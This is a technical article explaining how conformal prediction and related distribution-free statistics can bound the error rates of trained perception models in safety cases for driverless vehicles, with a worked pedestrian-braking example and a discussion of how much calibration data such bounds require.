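# Distribution-free error bounds for AI components in system safety arguments

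## What a system safety argument needs from each component

A distribution-free error bound is a statistical limit on how badly or how often a trained model errs, computed from a sample of labelled cases. It holds for any distribution of cases, provided the sample is suitably related to future cases. Researchers working on self-driving cars and robots have begun to use these bounds in safety arguments where a proof about the trained model is infeasible.

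### Safety cases and contracts

Engineers in defence, civil aviation and infrastructure present a safety argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's procedure for equipment projects, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe. BSI's *safety case* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, uses "acceptably safe" instead. Both limit the claim in this way to one application and one environment. Where a subsystem has its own safety case, the ministry also expects the project to reconcile it with the case for the whole system, including the assumptions that each makes about the other.

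Makers of driverless cars now have to write such arguments for regulators. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as "built around a safety-case approach". The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The manufacturer submits claims, arguments and evidence, and an authority reviews them. The rules set no fixed test procedures, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

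A component is any part of the system with defined inputs and outputs, such as a detector, a brake controller or the brakes themselves. A component's contract states assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs that hold when those assumptions are met. Compositional verification uses these contracts to prove a property of the whole system. Engineers check each component against its own contract, then check that the contracts together imply the property.

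*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a taxiway. It splits the system into a conventional part, M1, and a perception part, M2. M1 consists of the controller and the aircraft's physical response to the controller's commands. M2 consists of the camera and the neural network that estimates position and heading from the images. Property P is that the aircraft never strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

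The reasoning runs on triples of the form ⟨A, M, P⟩: an assumption, a component and a property. A triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Two triples give the result:

- ⟨A, M1, P⟩: the controller and aircraft keep P as long as the estimates satisfy A.
- ⟨true, M2, A⟩: the camera and network satisfy A, with nothing further assumed.
- Hence ⟨true, M1 with M2, P⟩: the whole system keeps P.

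For the first triple, the team used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to show that M1 is safe when all the estimates are correct. They then computed the weakest assumption that keeps M1 safe, which excludes only the sequences of estimates that could lead the aircraft into an error. With position and heading each divided into three bands, M1 had 99 states, and an assumption stated over the estimates alone had 7. A version that also refers to the aircraft's true position allows some wrong estimates. In one state, with the aircraft far to one side and sharply turned, three of the nine possible estimates keep it safe, and two of those three are wrong.

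The second triple is where the method stalls. Păsăreanu and colleagues judged a formal check of it infeasible.

### Why a trained perception model breaks the method

One obstacle to proving a network correct is that nobody can write an exact specification for it. The network learns from labelled pictures because no one has a formula for which pictures show a pedestrian at 8 metres. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, observed that researchers had no agreed formal definition of correctness for such models. They also calculated that the input space for a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible values, a number with more than four million digits.

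Verification tools for neural networks have improved. In 2018 the same three researchers reported proofs for 177 regions of the input space of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose networks each take five numbers as input. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites results on networks as large as those used in real control and perception tasks. Those results still hold only for the input sets that the analyst specifies. To cover every picture the camera might take, the analyst would also need a mathematical model of the camera, the light and the street.

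A safety proof can use a limit on the network's error instead of a model of the images. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) writes the network's output as the true quantity plus an error term, and the proof needs a limit on that term. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a related object, the perception contract, which maps each true state to a set of outputs wide enough to contain whatever the network produces there. If the controller is safe for every output in the set, it is safe with the network.

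Someone still has to establish the limit on a component's error. Geng and colleagues point out that a worst-case limit usually rests on strong assumptions, and they cite earlier work on vision-based controllers that used a hand-picked limit and so had no formal guarantee for its analysis. They instead estimate the limit from data and accept that it will hold with high probability rather than always.

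### A vehicle that brakes for pedestrians

One example is a small self-driving delivery vehicle on streets full of pedestrians. A camera model estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and a second trained model predicts the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds. A conventional controller uses both outputs to decide when to brake.

Suppose the vehicle travels at 5 metres per second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 5 metres to stop. Its engineers allow the camera model to overestimate the distance by at most 1 metre, and the pedestrian to end up at most half a metre closer than predicted. A controller that brakes before the predicted gap falls below 6.5 metres then always leaves at least 5 metres for stopping, if the brakes work and delays are negligible. This is an example of the first triple, with "both errors stay within their limits" as the assumption and "the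 vehicle stops in time" as the property.

The target is at most 1 unsafe encounter in 1,000. An encounter is one approach to one pedestrian, and it is unsafe if the vehicle fails to stop short of the pedestrian. According to the proof, an encounter can be unsafe only if at least one error exceeds its limit. So the engineers meet the target if they can show that no more than 1 encounter in 1,000 has an error that exceeds its limit. The true rate of unsafe encounters may well be lower, since many such errors do no harm.

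In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) verified a simplified emergency-braking system with three components: perception, control and the vehicle's actuator. They proved the control contract with a proof checker. They assumed that the actuator's full braking works at least 99% of the time, with 99.9% confidence. The perception contract requires a distance estimate within a set error. They derived part of it from sensor manufacturers' guarantees and tested part of it in simulation. This gave a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system with the same computing budget.

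Whole-system testing counts the regulator's event directly and needs no argument about how the components fit together. But any change to the vehicle invalidates the earlier tests, and developers retrain perception models often. With contracts, only the changed component needs new evidence. However, the braking study leaves out the hardest part, a trained network processing images of real streets. Its "camera" is the true distance plus a little random noise, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to later work.

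### What the braking proof needs from each bound

A bound is useful to the safety proof only if it limits the probability of the component error that could make the system unsafe. For the delivery vehicle, that error is overestimating the distance to a pedestrian by more than 1 metre. Underestimates cause needless braking but are safe. Benchmark accuracy and average error are the wrong quantities to bound, since a camera model with an average error of 20 centimetres can still overestimate a particular distance by 3 metres. If the model misses a pedestrian altogether, it produces no distance estimate, so the engineers must explicitly count the miss as a violation or the statistics will omit it.

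The unit of the error rate also matters, because a per-frame rate doesn't determine the per-encounter rate. Suppose the limit fails to hold in 1 frame in 1,000, and an encounter lasts 100 frames. About 1 encounter in 1,000 is affected if the bad frames fill whole encounters, but 1 in 10 is affected if each bad frame falls in a different encounter. The length of a run matters for the same reason. Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed monitoring a taxiing aircraft's network by checking its outputs against their assumption, and they estimated the network's error probabilities from 11,108 images. The probability that the network violates the assumption at some point rose towards 1 as the run grew longer, even for the more accurate of two networks. Whoever has to accept the risk also needs a rate per hour. A vehicle that meets 20 pedestrians an hour and just satisfies the 1-in-1,000 target has an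 unsafe encounter every 50 hours on average.

Every bound also comes with operating conditions. In the braking study, the radar's guarantee applies only if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's only if the air is free of rain and snow. Zheng and colleagues propose that a learned component's contract list its sensor quality, environment and response time in the same way. Vin and colleagues count a run as satisfying a contract if the assumption implies the guarantee, so a night-time run automatically satisfies a daylight-only contract, however wrong the camera model was. Narrowing the assumption therefore makes a contract easier to satisfy but less useful. The safety case needs separate evidence that the assumption holds on the actual route.

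Because the bound comes from a sample, the engineers must also state how much they trust the sample. A camera model that breaks its limit in 1 encounter in 100, ten times the allowed rate, would still get through 300 test encounters without a violation about 5% of the time. Vin and colleagues include this confidence in their definition of sound evidence. If a testing procedure with confidence c is repeated many times, it must give a correct lower bound on the probability of success in at least a fraction c of the repetitions. A safety case therefore needs both the rate at which the component fails and the probability that the engineers have misjudged that rate.

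Finally, the bounds on the two models have to combine. In the braking study, contracts that hold with probabilities p1 and p2 hold together with probability at least p1 + p2 − 1. Two bounds of 99.95%, one for distance and one for path, would just meet the vehicle's target. The 99% assumed for the brakes in that study would allow ten times the target's failure probability, even if neither model made a mistake. The two bounds must also refer to the same encounters under compatible conditions. Zheng and colleagues insist that a probabilistic guarantee keep its statistical assumptions attached when it enters a system-level argument, where they are easy to lose.

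### The terms of a conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction is the best-known way to get an error bound from data without a model of the data. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for autonomous systems because it "requires no assumptions on learned models and underlying data distributions". The bound is called distribution-free because it is valid whether the errors follow a bell curve or have a long tail of very large errors.

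The method needs a calibration set, which is a set of labelled cases that the developers did not use in training. For the delivery vehicle, these could be 500 recorded encounters in which a laser scanner measured the true distance. Each case gets a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse the model's output fits the truth. Here the score might be the largest overestimate of distance in any frame of the encounter. The method uses one of the highest scores as the bound, and which one depends on the number of cases and the failure rate the engineers will accept.

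Once the bound is known, the model returns a prediction set instead of a single answer. If the bound is 0.9 metres and the camera model's estimate is 8 metres, the prediction set is every distance from 7.1 metres upwards. For a classifier, the set is a list of labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist".

This set has a guarantee called marginal coverage, which means that it contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted failure rate. "Marginal" means that the probability is averaged over both the new case and the calibration set. If δ were 1 in 1,000 and we repeatedly collected 500 fresh encounters, recomputed the bound, and applied it to one new pedestrian, the bound would hold in at least 999 of every 1,000 repetitions on average.

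The method assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. For example, if 501 records are drawn at random without replacement from 1,000 encounters, the first 500 can be used for calibration and the last treated as the new case. The records are exchangeable because any of the 501 could equally have come last. They are not independent, because each draw changes which records remain, so exchangeability is the weaker condition. Successive frames of a single approach may not be exchangeable. The camera model's error might shrink from 2 metres when the pedestrian is far away to 20 centimetres close up, making a falling sequence of errors much more probable than a rising one. A bound from the last frames of one approach would then be far too low for the first frames of the next. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by treating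 a whole trajectory as one case.

An engineer could therefore calibrate on whole encounters, count missed pedestrians as violations, and report that the distance error stays within its bound with probability at least 99.95%. The braking proof needs a specified event, unit, operating conditions and confidence, in a form that can be combined. Which of these does the engineer's statement provide?

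## Calibrating an error bound for one component

The statement that the distance error stays within its bound in at least 99.95% of encounters specifies the event and the unit, but not the operating conditions or the confidence level. The team has to take the operating conditions from its records of where and when it collected the encounters. The standard calibration method doesn't provide a confidence level, because its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, but a small change to the method adds one.

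### Split conformal prediction

The standard method is split conformal prediction, in which the engineers split their labelled data into one part for training the model and another for calibrating it. Suppose they have n = 1,000 recorded encounters for calibration and accept a failure rate of 1% (statisticians usually write this rate as α instead of δ). This is 20 times the camera model's 0.05% limit in the braking proof, but 1,000 encounters are too few to support a rate that low.

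Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a general procedure. For the camera model it has four steps:

1. Train the model on other data and freeze it. Choose the nonconformity score, here the largest overestimate in an encounter.
2. Run the model on the n calibration encounters and compute a score for each. An encounter in which the model misses the pedestrian scores infinity.
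3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Since 1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, the threshold is the 991st smallest score.
4. For each new case, return every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold.

For the camera model, step 4 subtracts the threshold from the estimated distance. For a classifier, the program scores each possible label and returns those whose scores meet the threshold.

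The threshold can be infinite, in which case the prediction set contains every possible answer. This happens with fewer than 99 calibration encounters, because the required rank exceeds the number of scores. It also happens if the model misses the pedestrian in 10 or more of the 1,000 encounters, however accurate its other estimates are.

Any score gives valid coverage, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision, because a poor score produces sets too large to be useful. If the camera's errors grow with distance, for instance, a score in metres gives a limit that is larger than necessary at close range. Dividing each error by the estimated distance gives a limit that shrinks as the pedestrian gets nearer.

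### Why the threshold covers the next case

The proof of coverage ranks the new encounter's score together with the 1,000 calibration scores, assuming that no two are equal. Exchangeability makes every ordering of the 1,001 scores equally probable, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. Its chance of being among the 991 smallest is therefore 991 in 1,001.

The new score is among the 991 smallest of the 1,001 scores exactly when it falls below the threshold, which is the 991st smallest calibration score. If it is among them, at most 990 calibration scores lie below it, so the threshold lies above it. If it isn't, at least 991 calibration scores lie below it, including the threshold. Coverage is therefore exactly 991/1,001, or just over 99%.

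In general, coverage is k/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − α because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Rounding up adds less than 1 to the rank, so coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). In the example, this upper limit is 99.1%. The calculation uses n + 1 because the new case is ranked along with the n calibration cases. An engineer who took the 990th of the 1,000 scores would get average coverage of only 98.9%.

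The upper limit requires that no scores are tied. If the engineers rounded every error to the nearest metre, most scores might be 0 or 1, and a threshold of 1 metre might cover 99.9% of encounters. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow for ties by adding to the upper limit the probability that the new score equals one of the others. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, suggest breaking ties with a little random noise. The lower limit holds even with ties, so they can make a safety argument overcautious but not unsound.

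A bad model gets the same coverage as a good one but needs a larger threshold. The training data can come from a simulator, because only the calibration data and the new cases need to come from the same distribution (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*).

### What the probability averages over

The 99% coverage is marginal, which means it is an average over calibration sets as well as new encounters. Lindemann and colleagues checked such a guarantee on a simulated robot that locates two targets with noisy sensors. The coverage target was 95%, and each of the 500 repetitions used a fresh calibration set. Measured coverage was 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 cases.

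A vehicle manufacturer calibrates only once and installs the same threshold in every vehicle. Colombo (2026) describes this as the ordinary practice in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*. If the calibration set happens to contain too few bad encounters, the threshold is too low for every pedestrian the fleet meets afterwards. The errors are then not independent, as Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Classification with Reject Option*.

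The manufacturer cares about the coverage of the installed threshold, meaning the fraction of all future encounters whose error stays within it. Once the engineers have calibrated, this fraction is fixed, but they don't know its value. Across calibration sets, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k if the encounters are independent and the scores have no ties.

Each score has a percentile, which is the fraction of future encounters with a smaller score. The percentiles of independent encounters are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors in metres. The threshold's coverage is the 991st smallest of 1,000 of these percentiles, so it has a Beta(991, 10) distribution, with a mean of 99.0% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The standard deviation shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n.

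Experiments show this spread. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages with a target error rate of 5%, then tested it on 1,000 others. Over eight random splits, the error rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. Part of that range comes from the limited size of the test sets, and Vovk reports that other splits usually gave fewer errors. Colombo repeated the basic method on ten random splits of several data sets, also with a 5% target. The standard deviation of coverage was 1.1 percentage points on aerofoil noise measurements and 0.4 points on a much larger set of small images.

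### From an average to a stated confidence

The engineers' claim that the 991st score gives 99% coverage is false for nearly half of all calibration sets. Let L be the unknown distance error that the camera model exceeds in exactly 1% of all encounters. Coverage is less than 99% when the 991st score is below L, which happens when 9 or fewer of the 1,000 calibration encounters have errors above L. The number of errors above L follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10, and the probability of 9 or fewer is 46%. The shortfall in coverage is usually small, but for 1 calibration set in 20 the true failure rate is above about 1.6%.

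Choosing a higher rank reduces this risk. The 996th score is below L only if 4 or fewer encounters exceed L, which has a probability of 2.9%. Rank 996 is the lowest that gives 99% coverage with 95% confidence.

| Rank of the score used as threshold | Average coverage | Calibration sets with true coverage below 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 991 | 99.0% | 46% |
| 993 | 99.2% | 22% |
| 995 | 99.4% | 6.6% |
| 996 | 99.5% | 2.9% |
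| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.004% |

The drawback is a larger limit, since the threshold is now the fifth-largest error in the sample instead of the tenth-largest. The increase in metres depends on the tail of the camera's error distribution.

Vovk proved the exact binomial condition for any sample size, failure rate and confidence. He also showed that it follows from older work on tolerance regions, which are ranges that contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. Samuel Wilks published the basic version in 1941.

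Many papers use a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value. The formula raises the coverage level by √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where δ is now the accepted probability of a misleading calibration set. For n = 1,000 encounters and δ = 5%, this raises the required coverage from 99% to 102.9%, which is impossible. Lindemann and colleagues also give a version intended for small failure rates, but it adds 1.4 percentage points, which still puts the required coverage above 100%. At the failure rates that matter for safety, engineers should use the exact binomial calculation, which any statistics package can do.

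A confidence statement requires independent encounters, while the average guarantee requires only exchangeable ones. Suppose the engineers have exactly 1,001 records and draw 1,000 of them at random for calibration. The average guarantee holds for the remaining record, but coverage for that particular calibration set is either 0 or 100% because only one record is left. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore restrict their calibration-conditional results to independent data.

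They also prove a negative result for full conformal prediction, the older form of the method, which uses all the data for both training and calibration and retrains the model for every candidate answer. It has the same average guarantee as split conformal prediction, but for some scores its coverage can fall to zero for a fraction of data sets that is close to α. Their counterexample is deliberately artificial, but ruling out such cases in a safety argument requires a further assumption. Split conformal prediction takes less compute and gives the stronger guarantee.

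A regulator who approves hundreds of separately calibrated products could use the average guarantee to limit the expected number of failures across all of them. But a safety case covers one product with one threshold, and whoever accepts the risk wants to know about that product. Vin and colleagues' definition of sound evidence requires a stated confidence, and the 991st score doesn't come with an acceptable one. Lindemann and colleagues use the average guarantee throughout their survey of control methods, but they say that every algorithm in it can be adapted to give a guarantee with a stated confidence. An engineer who uses one of those results in a safety case has to make that change.

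### Starting from a fixed limit

Split conformal prediction starts with a failure rate and returns an error limit in metres. The braking proof already sets the limit at 1 metre, so the engineers need the failure rate instead. They can count the violations, meaning errors above 1 metre, in their 1,000 encounters and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the largest failure rate at which the probability of seeing that many violations or fewer is at least 5%. With 95% confidence, the bound is 0.30% for no violations, 0.91% for 4 and 1.05% for 5.

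A 1% target therefore allows at most four violations. The 996th score also has four scores above it, because both methods solve the same binomial equation. Vovk compares the two methods and says researchers have found the direct count "surprisingly difficult to beat".

For a fixed contract, the direct count is the better choice. It is easy to audit, needs no prediction sets, and works for any yes-or-no event, including a violation of the whole contract. But if the test fails because the error exceeds 1 metre in 12 encounters, the engineers learn only that the camera model probably misses its target, not which limit it could meet. They can't try 1.1 metres, then 1.2, on the same data and report the first limit that passes as if they had chosen it in advance. The 996th score gives them a limit directly. If it is 1.3 metres, the controller can brake at a predicted gap of 6.8 metres instead of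 6.5, and the proof still holds.

### Bounding the average harm instead of the number of errors

Some errors do more harm than others. Bates and colleagues give the example of a program that reads brain scans, where the loss from omitting the correct diagnosis is 100 for a stroke and 0.1 for a normal scan. The risk is the average loss over future cases. Their risk-controlling prediction sets keep the risk below a chosen level α with a chosen confidence, such as 90%.

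The engineers begin with a family of prediction sets that grow as a single setting, λ, increases. For the camera model, λ could be the margin in metres. The loss must never rise as the set grows. For each λ, the engineers compute the average loss on the calibration set and an upper confidence bound on the true risk. They then choose the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that value and at every larger one.

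The engineers can search over many settings without the usual statistical penalty. Let λ* be the setting at which the true risk equals α. Since the true risk never rises with λ, any setting with a true risk above α must lie below λ*. The engineers could only have chosen such a setting if the upper bound at λ* was below α, so the bound must have been wrong at that one setting. With 95% confidence bounds, this happens at most 5% of the time.

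The size of the guarantee depends on the choice of confidence bound. For losses of 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues say engineers should always use the exact binomial bound, which again makes the camera model's margin the 996th score. For graded losses, they recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is tighter when the losses vary little.

A graded loss would not work for the braking proof, though, because the proof depends on how many encounters exceed the limit. An average loss of 1% could mean that 1% of encounters have a loss of 1, or that 10% have a loss of 0.1. Graded losses suit a later step, such as estimating injuries, provided that the safety case includes a justification for the number assigned to each kind of harm.

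### When a larger setting is not always safer

Engineers also have to limit needless braking, which increases as the margin grows. They may want to adjust the detector's sensitivity as well as the margin, and the settings then have no single order from risky to safe. *Learn then Test* (2021) presents a method for such cases. The engineers list candidate settings and use calibration data to test, for each one, the hypothesis that its risk is above the target. They may use any setting for which they reject that hypothesis. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the method for any trained model and treats miscoverage as one of many possible risks.

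Each extra setting is another chance to pass by luck, so the tests must be stricter. The simplest correction divides the 5% error allowance by the number of settings. With 20 settings, each gets 0.25%, and a setting meets the 1% target only if it has at most 1 violation in 1,000 encounters, rather than at most 4. Alternatively, the engineers can fix an order beforehand, test each setting at the full 5% and stop at the first failure. If the promising settings come first, they avoid the stricter limit, but a bad choice near the start ends the search before later settings are tested. The method's main advantage is that the engineers can tune several settings and still make a valid claim from the same data.

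Conformal risk control again gives the average guarantee. It requires a loss that has a known maximum and never rises as the set grows. The engineers add up the calibration losses, add the maximum loss to stand in for the new case, and divide by n + 1. They choose the smallest set for which the result is at most α. If each loss is 0 or 1, this allows 9 violations, since (9 + 1)/1,001 is just under 1%, and the threshold is the 991st score. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the coverage of split conformal prediction this way, then extend the argument to other losses.

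The correction for sample size is at most 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 encounters and a maximum loss of 1, and the data need only be exchangeable. But the result limits the expected loss averaged over both calibration sets and new cases, so it has the same weakness as the 991st score. It is useful for comparing designs, or for a system that its operators recalibrate often. The final claim about an installed threshold needs one of the methods that give a confidence level.

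### Errors in practice

The proofs assume that the engineers follow the procedure exactly. A common mistake is to calibrate on training data. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they have trained on, so a threshold from those examples is likely to be too low, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain. A team makes a less obvious version of this mistake when it pools the frames from all its drives and splits them at random, because pictures of the same pedestrian on the same street then end up in both the training and calibration sets. Retraining the model on the calibration encounters while keeping the old threshold is also invalid, because the team calibrated that threshold for the old model.

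Tuning on the calibration set causes a similar problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues set an exercise in which a researcher has two trained models, picks the one with the smaller calibration error and uses its threshold. The coverage guarantee no longer holds, because the choice favours a model that happened to do well on that sample. The effect grows with the number of models. Suppose a team calibrates 20 equally good camera models whose errors are unrelated, takes the 996th score of each as its limit and installs the model with the smallest limit. Each limit has a 2.9% chance of being too low, but the smallest of the 20 has a 44% chance. That 44% would be lower if the models' errors were related. The team should choose the model on separate data and then calibrate it once, or use *Learn then Test*, which accounts for the search.

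Treating correlated frames as separate cases can destroy the guarantee almost completely. Suppose there are 10 encounters of 100 frames each, and the distance error stays constant during an encounter. The data then contain 1,000 frame scores but only 10 different values. The 996th frame score is the largest of the 10 encounter errors, and all 10 are below L with a probability of 90%. An engineer who claimed 99% coverage with 95% confidence would be wrong for 9 calibration sets out of 10. Scoring each encounter as one case avoids this if the encounters are independent, which a hundred encounters from one foggy morning may not be.

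The bound limits the difference between the model's output and the recorded distance, which may itself be wrong. If the laser scanner reads 20 centimetres too long, every overestimate looks 20 centimetres smaller than it is, and the threshold comes out 20 centimetres too low. The engineers can add the scanner's known maximum error to the bound. Occasional gross labelling mistakes are harder to deal with, because a handful of the largest scores determines the threshold. Checking only the suspiciously large scores by hand introduces a bias, because it removes wrong labels that made the model look worse and leaves those that made it look better.

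Bellotti and Zhao advise testing coverage on fresh data even though the theory guarantees it, because a programming mistake can void the guarantee. Such a test would catch a sorting error or a threshold with the wrong sign, but not the laser's 20-centimetre error if the test labels came from the same laser.

Finally, a valid bound can be too large to use. Any model can reach 100% coverage if its prediction sets contain every possible answer, so a model's quality shows only in how small its sets are. If the 996th score were 3 metres, the vehicle would have to brake at a predicted gap of 8.5 metres, and on a narrow street it might hardly move. The remedy is a better model or a better score, because lowering the confidence level shrinks the bound only by allowing more errors to exceed it.

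Designers who act only when a classifier's set contains a single label cannot assume that the 1% failure rate still applies. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derived the correct rate for two-label problems. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set is always wrong, so the error rate among single-label sets is (α − e)/s, where e is the share of empty sets and s is the share of single-label sets. Suppose a pedestrian classifier has a failure rate of exactly 1% and returns a single label in 20% of cases and both labels in the rest. All its errors then fall among the single-label sets, and 5% of those are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues also found incorrect formulas in several earlier papers. Two of those papers had nearly the right formula but did not correct for calibrating only once, so their rates were approximately right only for large calibration sets.

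## How much data a small error bound needs

The braking proof lets the camera model exceed its limit in at most 0.05% of encounters. With 95% confidence, 1,000 encounters without a violation show only that the rate is at most 0.30%, which is six times the allowed rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which is good advice for a failure rate of 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the variance of the installed threshold's coverage as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the target failure rate and n is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is just under 1 percentage point for α = 10%. For α = 0.1%, it is 0.1 points, as large as the failure rate itself.

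### Two lower limits on the sample

The first limit keeps the conformal threshold finite. The required rank, (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, cannot exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. A failure rate of 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 encounters, and 0.05% requires at least 1,999.

Meeting this limit guarantees the error bound only on average across calibration sets. With 999 encounters and the largest score as the threshold, the true failure rate is above 0.1% for 37% of calibration sets.

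A stated confidence needs more data. With the largest score as the threshold, the true failure rate is above ε only if none of the n encounters has an error among the worst fraction ε, which has a probability of (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep this probability at or below an accepted level δ, the engineers need

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For small ε the denominator is close to −ε, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so 95% confidence takes about 3/ε encounters. A lower-ranked score would need more encounters. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) uses the binomial calculation behind the direct count of violations, which gives the same formula when there are no violations.

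Raising the confidence level takes much less extra data than lowering the bound on the failure rate. For ε = 0.1%, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the requirement from 2,995 encounters to 4,603, whereas a bound ten times lower needs ten times the data.

### Two components against the whole vehicle

The delivery vehicle's target is 1 unsafe encounter in 1,000. Suppose the engineers accept a 5% chance of a wrong certificate, which means approving a vehicle that misses the target because the sample was lucky. If they test the whole vehicle, they need 2,995 encounters without a failure, or about 150 hours of driving at 20 encounters an hour.

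If the camera model and the path predictor are certified separately, they must share the allowed failure rate and the allowed chance of a wrong certificate, because their failure probabilities can add up. Each is allowed a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 and a 2.5% chance of a wrong certificate, so each needs 7,376 labelled encounters without a violation.

| Tested item | Rate to show | Chance of a wrong certificate | Encounters with no violation | Encounters with one violation |
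|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vehicle | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Each of two components | 1 in 2,000 | 2.5% | 7,376 | about 11,140 |
| Each of five components | 1 in 5,000 | 1% | 23,024 | about 33,190 |

The component tests are also harder to pass. A vehicle that fails in 1 in 10,000 encounters, a tenth of its target rate, passes the whole-vehicle test 74% of the time. Two components that are each at a tenth of their target rates both pass only 48% of the time, assuming separate test sets. The component tests also count harmless violations.

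The engineers must choose the permitted number of violations before the test. If they plan for 2,995 encounters, see one failure and extend the test to 4,742, a vehicle that fails at exactly the target rate has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Dietrich and colleagues point out a related mistake in earlier work, which counted the violations and then used that count to set the conformal error rate. They correct this by dividing δ by n + 1, the number of possible counts. For 2,995 cases without a violation, the correction raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.37%. The direct count doesn't require this correction, because the engineers fixed the limit in metres from the start.

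### When splitting the vehicle pays

Testing the vehicle's components separately doesn't by itself save data. The component tests need two and a half times as many encounters as the whole-vehicle test if both models use the same recordings, and five times as many if each model has its own. There are three ways to offset this increase.

One is to reuse recordings. Engineers can run a new camera model on old pictures whose true distances they know. A whole-vehicle test is hard to replay, because a new version might brake at a different moment and change what happens next. Suppose the engineers plan ten versions of the camera model. Dividing the camera model's 2.5% allowance equally among them gives 0.25% each, and 11,980 recorded encounters are then enough for all ten, compared with 29,950 encounters for testing ten versions of the whole vehicle. The saving disappears if the developers use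 results from the test recordings to improve the next version.

Another option is to find cheaper labels. A person can drive the recording vehicle while a laser scanner measures the distances, so nobody has to trust an unproven controller near pedestrians. If the same recordings serve both models, the component route is cheaper when a labelled encounter costs less than about 41% of a whole-vehicle test encounter.

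The third is to prove part of the system. A proved controller uses none of the failure allowance. If the engineers also replaced the path predictor with a worst-case limit on how fast a pedestrian can move, the camera model could use the full allowance and would need only 2,995 encounters. Vin and colleagues' braking study gained its advantage over whole-system testing in much the same way.

### Failure rates of one in a billion hours

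A target of 1 in 1,000 encounters is modest for safety-critical engineering. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a limit for civil aircraft of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, which officially did not cover software faults. They consider this limit reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one vehicle would need about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours, and 10,000 vehicles would need about 34 years.

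Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the same argument for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 114 years with 10,000 copies on test. They then examined three possible ways out:

- Reliability growth models predict a program's failure rate from how quickly it improved as programmers removed bugs. For one experimental program, the model predicted that 23 bugs would have to go before the program met the target, and that finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.
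- Accelerated testing works for a system that receives an input once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, which would need only 16 days. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.
- Redundancy replaces one program with three that vote. If each fails on one input in a million, independently, two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Nor can testing establish independence at the required level. If shared failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

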